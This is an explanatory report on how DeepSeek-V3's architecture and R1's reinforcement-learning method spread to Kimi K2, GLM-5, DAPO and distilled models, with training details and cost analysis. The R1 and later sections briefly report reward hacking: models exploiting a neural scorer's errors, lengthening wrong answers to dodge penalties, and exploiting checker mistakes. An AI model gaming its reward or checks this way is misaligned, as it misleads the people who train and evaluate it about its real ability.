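Large models usually train with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit format, which in theory doubles their speed. The format covers a narrow range, so the software has to scale numbers to fit. If it uses one scale for a whole matrix, a single very large value can push the small ones to zero. DeepSeek gave every group of 128 activations (the intermediate results for a token) and every 128-by-128 block of weights its own scale, so an extreme value reduces precision only within its own group or block.

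Nvidia's H800 GPUs keep only about 14 bits of the running total when they add up 8-bit products, and in a test with sums of 4,096 products the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the total into a 32-bit register after every 128 products. The engineers also kept sensitive parts of the model, such as the router and the core of attention, at higher precision. They tested the method by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, and the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error in a 16-bit run.

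Sending tokens to experts on other machines took about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that overlaps the two but requires keeping two copies of the parameters in memory.

### What Moonshot kept and changed in Kimi K2

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, a little over half a year after V3. In a blog post, Shaowei Liu, an infrastructure engineer at the company, explained why the two models are so similar. Before training K2, Moonshot compared many architectures in small experiments, and the best only matched V3's. The team saw no reason to choose a worse design just to be different. K2 already had two untested changes, a new optimizer called Muon and more parameters, and the team didn't want to add a third.

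For K2, Moonshot kept V3's structure and changed four settings. *Kimi K2* (2025), its technical report, gives evidence for the two most important changes. In small models, adding experts while keeping eight active lowered the error without adding computation, so Moonshot went from 256 experts to 384. It also cut the number of attention heads from 128 to 64. In its tests, doubling the heads lowered the error by only 0.5 to 1.2%, but running K2 with 128 heads on a text of 128,000 tokens would have taken 83% more computation. This mattered because Moonshot was building K2 for agents, which often work with long texts.

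By Liu's figures, the extra experts made each GPU read about 2.5 gigabytes more from memory at each step of generating text, but halving the heads saved about 5 gigabytes. The cache stayed the same size, because c and r don't depend on the number of heads.

The remaining changes were minor. K2 has one ordinary feed-forward layer at the start where V3 has three, because Moonshot found uneven routing only in the first layer. Moonshot also dropped V3's rule for choosing experts by group, which Liu thought was of little use when each GPU held at most one expert.

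Moonshot was more selective about DeepSeek's training methods. It rejected DualPipe because the method keeps a second copy of the parameters, which would have taken up too much memory in a trillion-parameter model. It stored some intermediate results in 8 bits, in groups of 128 as DeepSeek had done, but did not calculate in 8 bits because early tests suggested that this might harm the model.

Although Moonshot used DeepSeek's design, it still had to train K2's weights from scratch, on 15.5 trillion tokens that it had collected and prepared itself. Good text is scarce, so the team had a language model rewrite factual passages in different styles, which it had not done for its previous model. It tested the method by scoring an early version of K2 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model scored 28.9 after training once on ten different rewrites, compared with 23.8 after training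 ten times on the original passages. By the usual estimate, K2's training took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as many as V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴.

### Mistral Large 3, GLM-5 and the wider count

The French company Mistral used V3's architecture for Mistral Large 3 with one main change. According to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026), it made the experts fewer and larger because this helps the model produce text faster. Moonshot had added experts instead, so the two companies disagreed about the best setting within the same design. Mistral could not simply have loaded DeepSeek's expert weights into its own experts, because they have different shapes. A comparison of architectures can't show what data Mistral used or how it trained the model.

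Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, already had a strong design of its own before adopting DeepSeek's. Its GLM-4.7 used grouped-query attention. In GLM-5, released in February 2026, Z.ai switched to latent attention and added DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a later method in which a small scoring component selects a limited number of earlier tokens, often 2,048, for each new token to attend to. Raschka thinks Z.ai made these changes to process long texts more efficiently. Z.ai also raised the number of experts from 160 to 256 and cut the number of layers from 92 to 78, probably because a GPU must process layers one after another.

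| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 744 billion |
| Active for each token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion | 40 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 78 |
| Model width | 7,168 | 7,168 | 6,144 |
| Experts to choose from | 256 | 384 | 256 |
| Experts used for each token | 8 + 1 shared | 8 + 1 shared | 8 + 1 shared |
| Expert width | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

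V3's weight matrices would not fit a model with GLM-5's width, so Z.ai needed its own weights. GLM-5 performed much better than GLM-4.7, but Raschka attributes most of the improvement to doubling the number of parameters and some to better training. DeepSeek's attention mechanism probably did more to make a model of that size affordable to run than to make it more capable.

By late November 2026, Raschka had counted latent attention or a close variant in 36 of the 138 entries in his gallery, as reported in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*. Six of the 36 are DeepSeek's own, and the other 30 come from about a dozen developers, including Tencent, Baidu, Ant Group and Meituan in China, Sarvam in India and Mistral in France. These developers made fewer than 30 separate decisions to adopt the method, because some entries are later versions of the same model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is a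 further-trained Kimi K3. Fourteen entries use DeepSeek Sparse Attention.

Grouped-query attention and its relatives are still the most common, with 96 entries, including Alibaba's Qwen3 models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Muse Spark Open. But some of these developers use experts much like V3's. Muse Spark Open, for example, sends each token to eight of 256 experts, though it has no shared expert. Developers have adopted parts of DeepSeek's design separately, since small experts don't require its more complicated attention.

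### Weights or report

As with LLaMA, a rival could read V3's architecture from the released files. Liu introduces K2's four changes as the differences a reader would find by comparing the two models' configuration files. But the files contain little about how DeepSeek trained the model:

| Ingredient | In the weights and code | Added by the report |
|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | All sizes and working code | An explanation |
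| Experts | Number, size and routing | Reasons for the choices |
| Load balancing | The final biases | The rule for adjusting them and its settings |
| 8-bit training | 8-bit weights with their scales | How to multiply accurately, and what to keep at higher precision |
| Training schedule | Nothing | Token count, learning rates and batch sizes |
| Data | Nothing | A brief outline |

Moonshot clearly used the report. Liu credits it, together with a later DeepSeek document on running V3, for the way K2 divides work between GPUs. *Kimi K2* cites it for a method of saving memory during training, and explains why Moonshot rejected DualPipe, DeepSeek's training schedule. Moonshot could weigh the schedule's drawbacks only because DeepSeek had published it.

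K2's learning rate schedule also resembles V3's. DeepSeek held V3's learning rate at 0.00022 until the model had processed 10 trillion tokens, and Moonshot held K2's at 0.0002 for 10 trillion tokens. Both then lowered the rate along a cosine curve to a tenth of its value. As with Yi's learning rates, the match could come from copying the report or from coincidence, and Moonshot credits the general method to other published work.

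The weights made the report believable because anyone could download V3, measure its abilities and check that the unusual attention worked in a model of 671 billion parameters. Liu trusted V3's structure because it had been shown to work at scale, while Moonshot's own ideas had not. The papers on V2 and its experts had described much of the design months before V3, yet the earliest adopter in Raschka's gallery is Kimi K2. This fits the idea that other companies were waiting for proof at a larger scale, but the gallery is selective, and Raschka notes that V3 itself attracted wide attention only after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025.

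Designs can also spread without weights, as the published methods that Meta combined in Llama 2 did. If DeepSeek had released a detailed report on V3 but not the model, Moonshot would probably have run much the same small experiments, perhaps with less confidence in the result. With the model but no report, Moonshot would have had the same architecture to test but much less help with training. On this evidence, the report was more useful than the model to a company building a successor.

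Neither the weights nor the technical report revealed much about the training data. DeepSeek disclosed that V3's 14.8 trillion tokens included a larger share of mathematics and code than V2's and covered more languages, but it did not name its sources or give their proportions. Meta disclosed more about Llama 3's data, and far more about the first LLaMA's.

### The $5.6 million run and the search behind it

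The best-known number in DeepSeek's report is V3's training cost of $5.576 million. This assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour for 2.788 million GPU-hours, nearly all of them for pretraining, which took less than two months on 2,048 GPUs. DeepSeek stated that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and ablations on architectures, algorithms and data. It therefore also excludes the cost of developing the R1-series model from which DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3.

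The training run still used less than a tenth of the operations Meta had used to train the 405-billion-parameter Llama. DeepSeek reported an MMLU score of 88.5 for V3, slightly above the 87.3 Meta had reported for its own model.

Spending at other companies gives some idea of how much the excluded work might cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. It puts the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. If DeepSeek's share fell in the same range, the compute behind V3 would have cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. This is only an illustration, because the three shares cover everything each company worked on, not a single model. Besides experiments,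 the remaining spending includes generating synthetic data and training models that the company never releases. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI also includes the trial runs that prepare for a final run in this remainder.

A laboratory that adopts a published design can skip much of the search for one. Latent attention started as one young researcher's idea, and Liang said that a team then spent months getting it to work. Moonshot did not have to come up with the idea or spend those months. It also learned from DeepSeek's published test that the method worked in a very large model, which a small laboratory can hardly find out by itself. Epoch AI cites latent attention as proof that laboratories with little compute can innovate, but adds that testing whether a new method still works at scale often takes a great deal of compute.

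Moonshot still had to do a good deal of its own research. It had to check V3's design against alternatives, find the best number of experts and heads for its purposes, and prepare its own data. Borrowing also created a new problem. The Muon optimizer made some attention scores grow dangerously large, and a standard fix does not work with latent attention, so Moonshot had to invent another. DeepSeek's report could not have described this problem, because DeepSeek trained V3 with a different optimizer, AdamW.

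If learning from others saves a lot of experimentation, followers should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. Denain and Wu found only weak signs of this pattern. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, but much of the difference depends on a rough estimate for one video model, and without that model's training cost MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, but its figures only cover spending up to mid-2025, well before GLM-5 came out, so they can't show whether DeepSeek's attention mechanism saved the company money.

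### Liang's case for publishing

In the 2024 interview, the journalist asked Liang whether competitors would soon copy latent attention. He replied that secrecy protects a company only for a while, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's real protection was its team, whose members gained know-how with each project and had built a culture that produced new ideas. In his view, the company therefore lost nothing by publishing, and its researchers had the satisfaction of seeing others follow their work. He added that technology held no secrets, but replicating it took time and money. A competitor that assembled a team and copied one generation would then have to catch up with the next.

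Liang gave investors a more commercial argument at a private meeting in May 2026. A transcript leaked in July, and firms that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed it to the *National Business Daily* (李 and 温, 2026, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*). Liang said DeepSeek prices access to its models to recover the cost of its equipment in about ten months, and that other companies that download the weights and sell access to them can't make a profit at that price. A developer that charged a hundred times its costs would be in trouble, because a host with costs twenty times as high could still undercut it. He also said few companies have both the will and the skill to run DeepSeek's models as cheaply as DeepSeek does, according to a report by 刘 (2026) for the business news service Yicai, *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*.

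The pricing argument applies to companies that deploy DeepSeek's models, not to those that train better ones, and Kimi K2 seriously weakens the broader claim that publishing does the publisher no harm. In Moonshot's tests, K2 solved 65.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 solved 38.8%. Much of that lead probably came from Moonshot's own data and post-training. But Moonshot used V3's architecture and about the same amount of training compute, and it could concentrate on data and post-training partly because DeepSeek had already solved other problems. Know-how protects DeepSeek best against companies that lack it, but those companies were never likely to overtake DeepSeek. A competitor with an equally good team can combine everything in the report with its own knowledge.

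Liang could answer that Moonshot published too, so DeepSeek was free to learn from K2. Openness has not obviously hurt DeepSeek's business. In 2026 the company raised about 51 billion yuan, and 刘 infers from the filings of three indirect investors that it was worth at least 325 billion yuan. Nobody knows what it would have been worth if it had kept V3's design secret, and part of its fame came from giving its models away.

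He is more convincing about how hard a team is to copy. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says DeepSeek's researchers rarely work overtime and management tries to leave half their time free for projects they choose. Other companies can't get that way of working from a technical report. But people can resign and take their know-how elsewhere, and Liang told the investors that DeepSeek's greatest risk had been losing its staff. He thought the new funding round had reduced that risk because employees now had share options.

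## DeepSeek-R1: a published method that others had to rework

DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, with the same base and architecture as V3. The released files do not record how DeepSeek trained it to reason, so outsiders had to learn that from the company's account and their own attempts to repeat the training.

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it trained the model. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, along with a technical report and a licence that let anyone sell or distill the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report, gives scores of 79.8% for R1, 79.2% for o1 and 39.2% for DeepSeek's earlier V3 on AIME 2024, a competition exam for American high-school students.

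### Training on checked answers

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero to find out whether reinforcement learning alone could teach a base model to reason. The team skipped the usual fine-tuning on example answers because it suspected that human solutions, which often leave out the checking and the mistakes, would stop the model from finding better ways to reason.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on questions whose answers a program can check. In mathematics the program compared the model's final answer with the correct one, and in programming it ran the model's code on test cases. A right answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The team avoided using a neural network to score these answers because a model in training tends to exploit the scoring network's mistakes. When DeepSeek did use a neural network to score helpfulness, the model's reward kept rising while its results on programming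 problems got worse.

A reward of 1 means little on a question the model nearly always gets right, so the algorithm needs an estimate of how well the model usually does. PPO, the standard algorithm, trains a second model to make that estimate, and this second model is often as large as the first. DeepSeek researchers had published a cheaper alternative in February 2024, called group relative policy optimization or GRPO. The model answers each question several times, and the group's average reward serves as the estimate. The advantage of answer i, whose reward is rᵢ, is:

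Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model answers a question four times and is right once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0:

- mean: 1/4 = 0.25
- standard deviation: √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4) = 0.433
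- advantage of the right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73
- advantage of each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

If two of four answers are right, the advantage would be 1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, which doesn't indicate which step went wrong, so the model has to learn that over many attempts.

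GRPO also discourages large changes to the model in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability by more than a fraction ε from its value when the model wrote the answers. A penalty of strength β discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek's January report gives the formula but not the values of ε and β.

R1-Zero's answers were good but hard to read, and they sometimes switched between languages. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained in four stages:

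1. It fine-tuned the model on a small set of readable solutions, which R1-Zero had drafted and V3 and human annotators had cleaned up.
2. It ran reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct solutions, added some 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model again on the whole set.
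4. It ran reinforcement learning once more, with checked answers for reasoning questions and neural judges for helpfulness and safety.

### What DeepSeek published in January and in September

The January release included the weights of R1 and R1-Zero, the order of the training stages, the GRPO formula and a description of the rewards. The report also described two failed approaches, which developers seldom disclose. One was to reward each step of a solution separately, but DeepSeek found that steps were hard to define and even harder to judge. The other was tree search, which had worked for Go, but generating text involves far more possible moves than a board game. Both were reasonable guesses about how o1 worked, so this roughly one-page account may have saved other laboratories a lot of time.

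DeepSeek withheld the training questions, the 800,000 examples, the training code and most of the settings. In September 2025 *Nature* published a revised version of the paper. Its long supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), filled many of the gaps:

| Ingredient | January 2025 | Added in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning questions | Types of task | Counts: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming contests, 22,000 in science, 15,000 in logic |
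| Settings | Few | Learning rates, batch sizes, answer lengths and other values |
| Training code | Nothing | A description of the system, but no code |
| Failures | Two abandoned approaches | Base models that proved too small |
| Cost | Nothing | 147,000 GPU-hours |

At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, R1's training cost $294,000, about 5% of what DeepSeek had reported for V3. Like the V3 figure, this leaves out the cost of earlier experiments, which for R1 used a model with 30 billion parameters. R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 GPUs. Since V3's base weights were already public, a company that had that many GPUs and knew everything else about the run could in principle have repeated it in just over eight days.

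The supplement contains some of what a team reproducing the method would have needed to know. DeepSeek's early attempts, with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, failed to improve on AIME, and the models began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. Only models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. The supplement also reports that PPO does much worse than GRPO with a setting that most public software uses by default, but nearly as well after careful tuning. A team that tried PPO in January and gave up might have blamed the algorithm for a problem caused by the setting.

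### Open-R1 and the small replications

A week after R1's release, Hugging Face started a public project to rebuild the missing training pipeline and data. Its progress report from early February, *Open-R1*, shows that much of the first week went on preparation. The team first checked that it could measure the released models correctly. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, its scores for the six small models DeepSeek had distilled from R1 came within about three points of DeepSeek's own. The team then added GRPO to TRL, its software library for post-training, so anyone could apply the algorithm to a model of their choice with about a dozen lines of code.

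Generating data was harder because R1's answers were long, averaging 6,000 tokens and sometimes exceeding 20,000. On 16 GPUs, the team could generate only eight answers at a time before the key-value cache filled up, so it moved to 32 GPUs, which could generate 32 answers at a time. Hugging Face's *open r1* (2025) later reported that models trained on the project's dataset matched DeepSeek's distilled ones. But this kind of distillation requires R1's answers, not its training method.

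Other people tried the method itself on a small scale. Within two weeks of the release, a project called TinyZero had trained a 3-billion-parameter model for less than $30, and the model had begun to check its own work, which DeepSeek had called the "aha moment". Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported similar results with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. These projects made the method look easy to copy.

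### DAPO: from 30 points to 50

A more demanding test came from ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok, working with Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. DeepSeek had applied R1-Zero's method to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and reported 47% on AIME 2024. The ByteDance team ran plain GRPO on the same base model and got 30%. In *DAPO* (2025), published on 17 March, the team suggested that DeepSeek might have left out details that a large run needs. It then added its own repairs one at a time:

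| Version | AIME 2024, % |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + cut-off answers left out of the update (overlong filtering) | 36 |
| + a higher upper limit for clipping (Clip-Higher) | 38 |
| + a gradual penalty for length (soft overlong punishment) | 41 |
| + averaging over all tokens in the group (token-level loss) | 42 |
| + questions that teach nothing replaced (dynamic sampling) | 50 |
| DeepSeek's run on the same base model | 47 |

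Two of the repairs deal with answers that are too long. Training software cuts off an answer at a maximum length, and a cut-off answer normally counts as wrong even if its reasoning was sound. Overlong filtering leaves these answers out of the update. Soft overlong punishment replaces the sudden failure with a penalty that rises linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480 tokens.

Clip-Higher lets GRPO increase a token's probability by more in each round of training. Early in training, the model's answers to the same question became nearly identical, so it stopped discovering new approaches. The team traced this to clipping. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted because its ceiling of 1.08 is above 1. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one unchanged.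 The difference compounds over rounds, so a token that rose as far as it could each time would get from 1% to 10% in 10 rounds instead of 13.

DAPO's token-level loss averages over all the tokens in a group of answers at once. GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer and then over the answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token answer. Long stretches of gibberish therefore went almost unpunished. The change added only one point, but the team found that it made training more stable.

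Dynamic sampling, which brought the largest gain, discards questions on which the model's answers are all right or all wrong, because they take up space in the batch without contributing to the update. As the model improves, it answers more and more questions correctly every time, so more of them have to be discarded. DAPO keeps sampling until the batch is full of useful questions. This means generating more text, but the team says it doesn't necessarily take longer, because most of the time in each round is spent waiting for a few very long answers.

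The size of each gain depends partly on the order in which the team added the repairs. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. The team averaged scores over 32 attempts at the exam, which removes much of the luck in answering but not the luck of a single training run. The 20-point rise is convincing, but the one- and two-point steps are weak evidence on their own.

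It is also unclear how much of the original 17-point shortfall came from omissions in DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek had trained on mathematics, code and science, while ByteDance trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. DeepSeek's January report mentioned a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer only for testing, but the September supplement shows that DeepSeek also used this limit in training. It was 60% higher than DAPO's limit. Better handling of overlong answers accounted for 9 of DAPO's 20 points, and DeepSeek may have run into that problem less often because of its higher limit.

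The supplement also shows that both teams sampled 16 answers per question, generated 8,192 answers per round and divided them into 16 updates. ByteDance had chosen these numbers six months before DeepSeek published them. They are ordinary powers of two, so the match may be coincidence, but it suggests that an experienced team can fill in many missing settings by itself. The teams disagreed about the drift penalty. ByteDance dropped it from DAPO on the grounds that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point, while DeepSeek kept a weak penalty and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

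ByteDance, which had to work out the parts missing from DeepSeek's published method, released its training code and the problems it trained on, each rewritten to have a whole-number answer that a program can easily check. Outsiders now had a method they could run, at least for the reinforcement learning stage.

### Two biases in the formula

Four days after DAPO was published, researchers at Sea AI Lab and two universities in Singapore argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the GRPO formula itself was biased in two ways (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

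One bias concerns answer length, which DAPO's token-level loss also addresses. In the example with four answers, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. GRPO divides this by the number of tokens in the answer, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is penalized 0.00058 per token and one of 10,000 tokens a tenth of that. The model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making its wrong answers longer. DeepSeek had presented R1-Zero's increasingly long answers as a sign that it was learning to think, but some of that growth may have come from this averaging. The team found the same averaging in all five public PPO implementations it examined, some of them older than R1, so people who used those instead of GRPO had the same problem.

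The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If 8 of 16 answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the advantages. If only one is right, the standard deviation is 0.24, and dividing multiplies them by about four. GRPO gives this extra weight to rare successes, which might be welcome, but it gives the same boost to questions that the model already gets right 15 times out of 16.

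The proposed fix, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), removes both divisions. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reached about the same accuracy as GRPO. Its wrong answers were much shorter, which saves computation, but the change doesn't explain the gap between 30 and 47. DAPO kept the division by the standard deviation and still passed DeepSeek's score.

Researchers were still working out the consequences in 2026. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares how the three methods use the standard deviation of a group's rewards. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. If p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, GRPO with large groups in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is smallest at p = 0.5 and grows towards both ends. This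 is the uneven weighting that Liu and colleagues had criticised.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies a further problem, which is that comparing answers within a group understates how far a right answer to a hard question beats the model's usual performance. This happens because the model learns only from groups with mixed results. Suppose the model solves a question 1% of the time. Any group of four that contains a right answer averages at least 0.25, so the right answer appears to beat the average by at most 0.75, but it beats the model's usual performance by 0.99. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error without removing it.

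### Qwen models and random rewards

Most early reproductions, including TinyZero and DAPO, started from Qwen2.5 models, some of which improved even when the reward had nothing to do with the answer. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Shao and colleagues in which training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, and training with random rewards raised it by 21.4. Random rewards helped Llama and OLMo models little or made them worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer exam.

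*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) confirmed the pattern, including Qwen's gains from rewarding wrong answers, and attributed it to contamination, since the test problems had probably been in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. On new problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also treats the effect as a switch from reasoning to memorised answers.

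Shao's team instead attributed the gains to clipping. Random rewards raise a token's probability as often as they lower it, so the changes should cancel out, but clipping tips the balance towards tokens the model was already likely to produce. Qwen was already likely to reason in the style of computer code, which helps with mathematics. But other researchers calculated that this effect is too small to explain the gains, and they found gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

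The dispute remains open, partly because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. In all the competing explanations, though, the improvement draws on something already in the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model on "questions" made of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem accompanied the tokens, and the same was true for a Qwen and a Llama model. The instruction could bring out behaviour that further training then reinforced, even without a real question or a real reward.

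The choice of prompt could also make reinforcement learning seem to teach more than it did. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38% across five mathematics tests when Liu and colleagues gave it only the questions, and 0% when they put the questions in R1's template, which tells the model to think before answering. A team that started with this template would have seen accuracy rise from zero, and could easily have credited reinforcement learning with skills that the template had suppressed. The same researchers found that V3's base model already wrote things like "wait" and "let's verify" before any reinforcement learning, so the "aha moment" was not always new. They could check this only because DeepSeek had released the base model's weights, along with R1-Zero's for comparison. Reinforcement learning did strengthen the habit, though. DeepSeek reports in its supplement that such words became five to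 seven times as frequent during training.

This makes the cheap replications much weaker evidence. A Qwen model's score on an old test could improve with a correct implementation of R1's method or with one that has a broken reward. DAPO's comparison is more reliable because ByteDance and DeepSeek used the same base model. Qwen's head start may have inflated all three scores, but it can't easily explain why one run reached 30 and the others 47 and 50.

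There is also good evidence that the method itself works. DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before any reasoning model was available to copy. The trained model scored 18.1% on AIME 2025, an exam written after the base model came out, while Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 4.6%. This is a little surprising, because DeepSeek's earlier attempt with a 7-billion-parameter model had failed. The method probably worked this time because Alibaba had trained Qwen2-Math heavily on mathematics. When Liu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a small Llama model, it barely improved, but it improved much more when they first pretrained it further on mathematical text. A rival who knew R1's method but had a weak base model would have gained little from it.

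### From the idea to a working run

OpenAI began selling o1 in September 2024, which showed publicly that long reasoning worked. DeepSeek matched o1 about four months later without seeing OpenAI's method, though it already had GRPO and a strong base model. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief research officer acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the ideas behind o1.

R1's report outlined the method publicly, and programmers had it running on small models within two weeks. An outside researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called R1 "quite influential" and linked it to almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models.

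ByteDance matched DeepSeek's result on a 32-billion-parameter model eight weeks after DeepSeek published its report. ByteDance may have begun earlier, and it had far more GPUs and experienced engineers than most of the people who downloaded R1. Its model was much smaller than R1 and trained only on mathematics. DeepSeek took eight months to publish its own settings, and by then other companies had found workable ones or adopted DAPO's.

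By late 2026 the repairs had become textbook material. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, has a chapter on Dr. GRPO and DAPO as standard tools. A team still has to work out which repairs its own run needs, and small experiments may not show this. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports training a 1-billion-parameter model for 80 steps on school arithmetic problems, where the choice between GRPO's variants hardly mattered. Dr. GRPO came out ahead by 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points in two runs, about the difference that chance alone produced. The prompt mattered far more. Training more than doubled the model's accuracy when the prompt included three worked examples, but barely changed it without them.

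DAPO's fixes address problems that appear when answers run to thousands of tokens and training lasts thousands of steps, so a team that can run only 80 steps on a small model would probably never see most of them. *Checking the Checkers* adds that the outcome also depends on the kinds of mistakes the answer-checking program makes and on whether the base model is capable enough to find and exploit them. Even with DAPO's code, a laboratory has to investigate both factors using its own checker and model.

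## Distillation from R1: what a student model inherits

A company could also get a reasoning model without reinforcement learning by fine-tuning an existing model on R1's answers. DeepSeek made the six small models it released alongside R1 this way.

### Three ways to learn from a teacher

The simplest kind of distillation is to fine-tune the student on text the teacher generated. This requires only an interface to the teacher, not its weights, as long as the interface returns the text the student should learn from. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts OpenAI's o1, which hid its reasoning steps, with R1, which displays them.

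Raschka notes that training on R1's text is not traditional distillation, in which the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token. The student therefore learns to continue from its own mistakes, which do not appear in text the teacher wrote.

Let s be the question plus the answer so far, T(v) the probability that the teacher gives to token v after s, and S(v) the student's probability for the same token. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, define the loss at each position as follows:

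- training on text: −log S(a), where a is the token the teacher wrote
- probability matching: the sum over all tokens v of T(v) × log(T(v) / S(v)), where s comes from the teacher's answer
- on-policy distillation: the sum over all tokens v of S(v) × log(S(v) / T(v)), where s comes from the student's answer

Swapping T and S changes what the student learns. Suppose the teacher sees two good ways to continue and one bad one, and compare two imperfect students:

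| | Good A | Good B | Bad | Probability-matching loss | On-policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Vague student | 34% | 33% | 33% | 0.35 | 0.89 |

Probability matching penalizes a student that concentrates on too few continuations, because it gives too little probability to other good ones. On-policy distillation penalizes that student less than one that spreads its probability too widely, which often generates text the teacher would be unlikely to produce.

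Both methods require the teacher's probabilities, which in practice means having its weights. In this form, they also require the two models to share a vocabulary, which models from different companies seldom do. Neither restriction applies when a developer trains on text the teacher generated.

### DeepSeek's comparison

DeepSeek tried two routes to a reasoning model on the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. It fine-tuned one copy on the 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1, and trained another directly with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, in which GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions and LiveCodeBench a set of recent programming problems:

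| Test | Qwen trained on R1's examples | Qwen trained by reinforcement learning | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 47.0 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 94.3 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.1 | 55.0 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.2 | 40.2 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek could have run the reinforcement learning better, since ByteDance later trained the same base model to a score of 50 on AIME. That score is still more than 20 points below the distilled model's.

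The fine-tuning also took very little compute. Even if every example ran to 6,000 tokens, the average Hugging Face found for R1's answers, training a 32-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a three-thousandth of V3's training compute. A few more passes would still use only a small fraction of V3's compute.

The models that Gudibande and colleagues trained to imitate ChatGPT in 2023 learned its style and little else, but they learned from far less text, most of it ordinary conversation. DeepSeek's examples probably totaled billions of tokens, and most were worked solutions that had passed a correctness check. Qwen2.5 was also a much stronger base model than LLaMA, so it had more latent ability for the examples to bring out.

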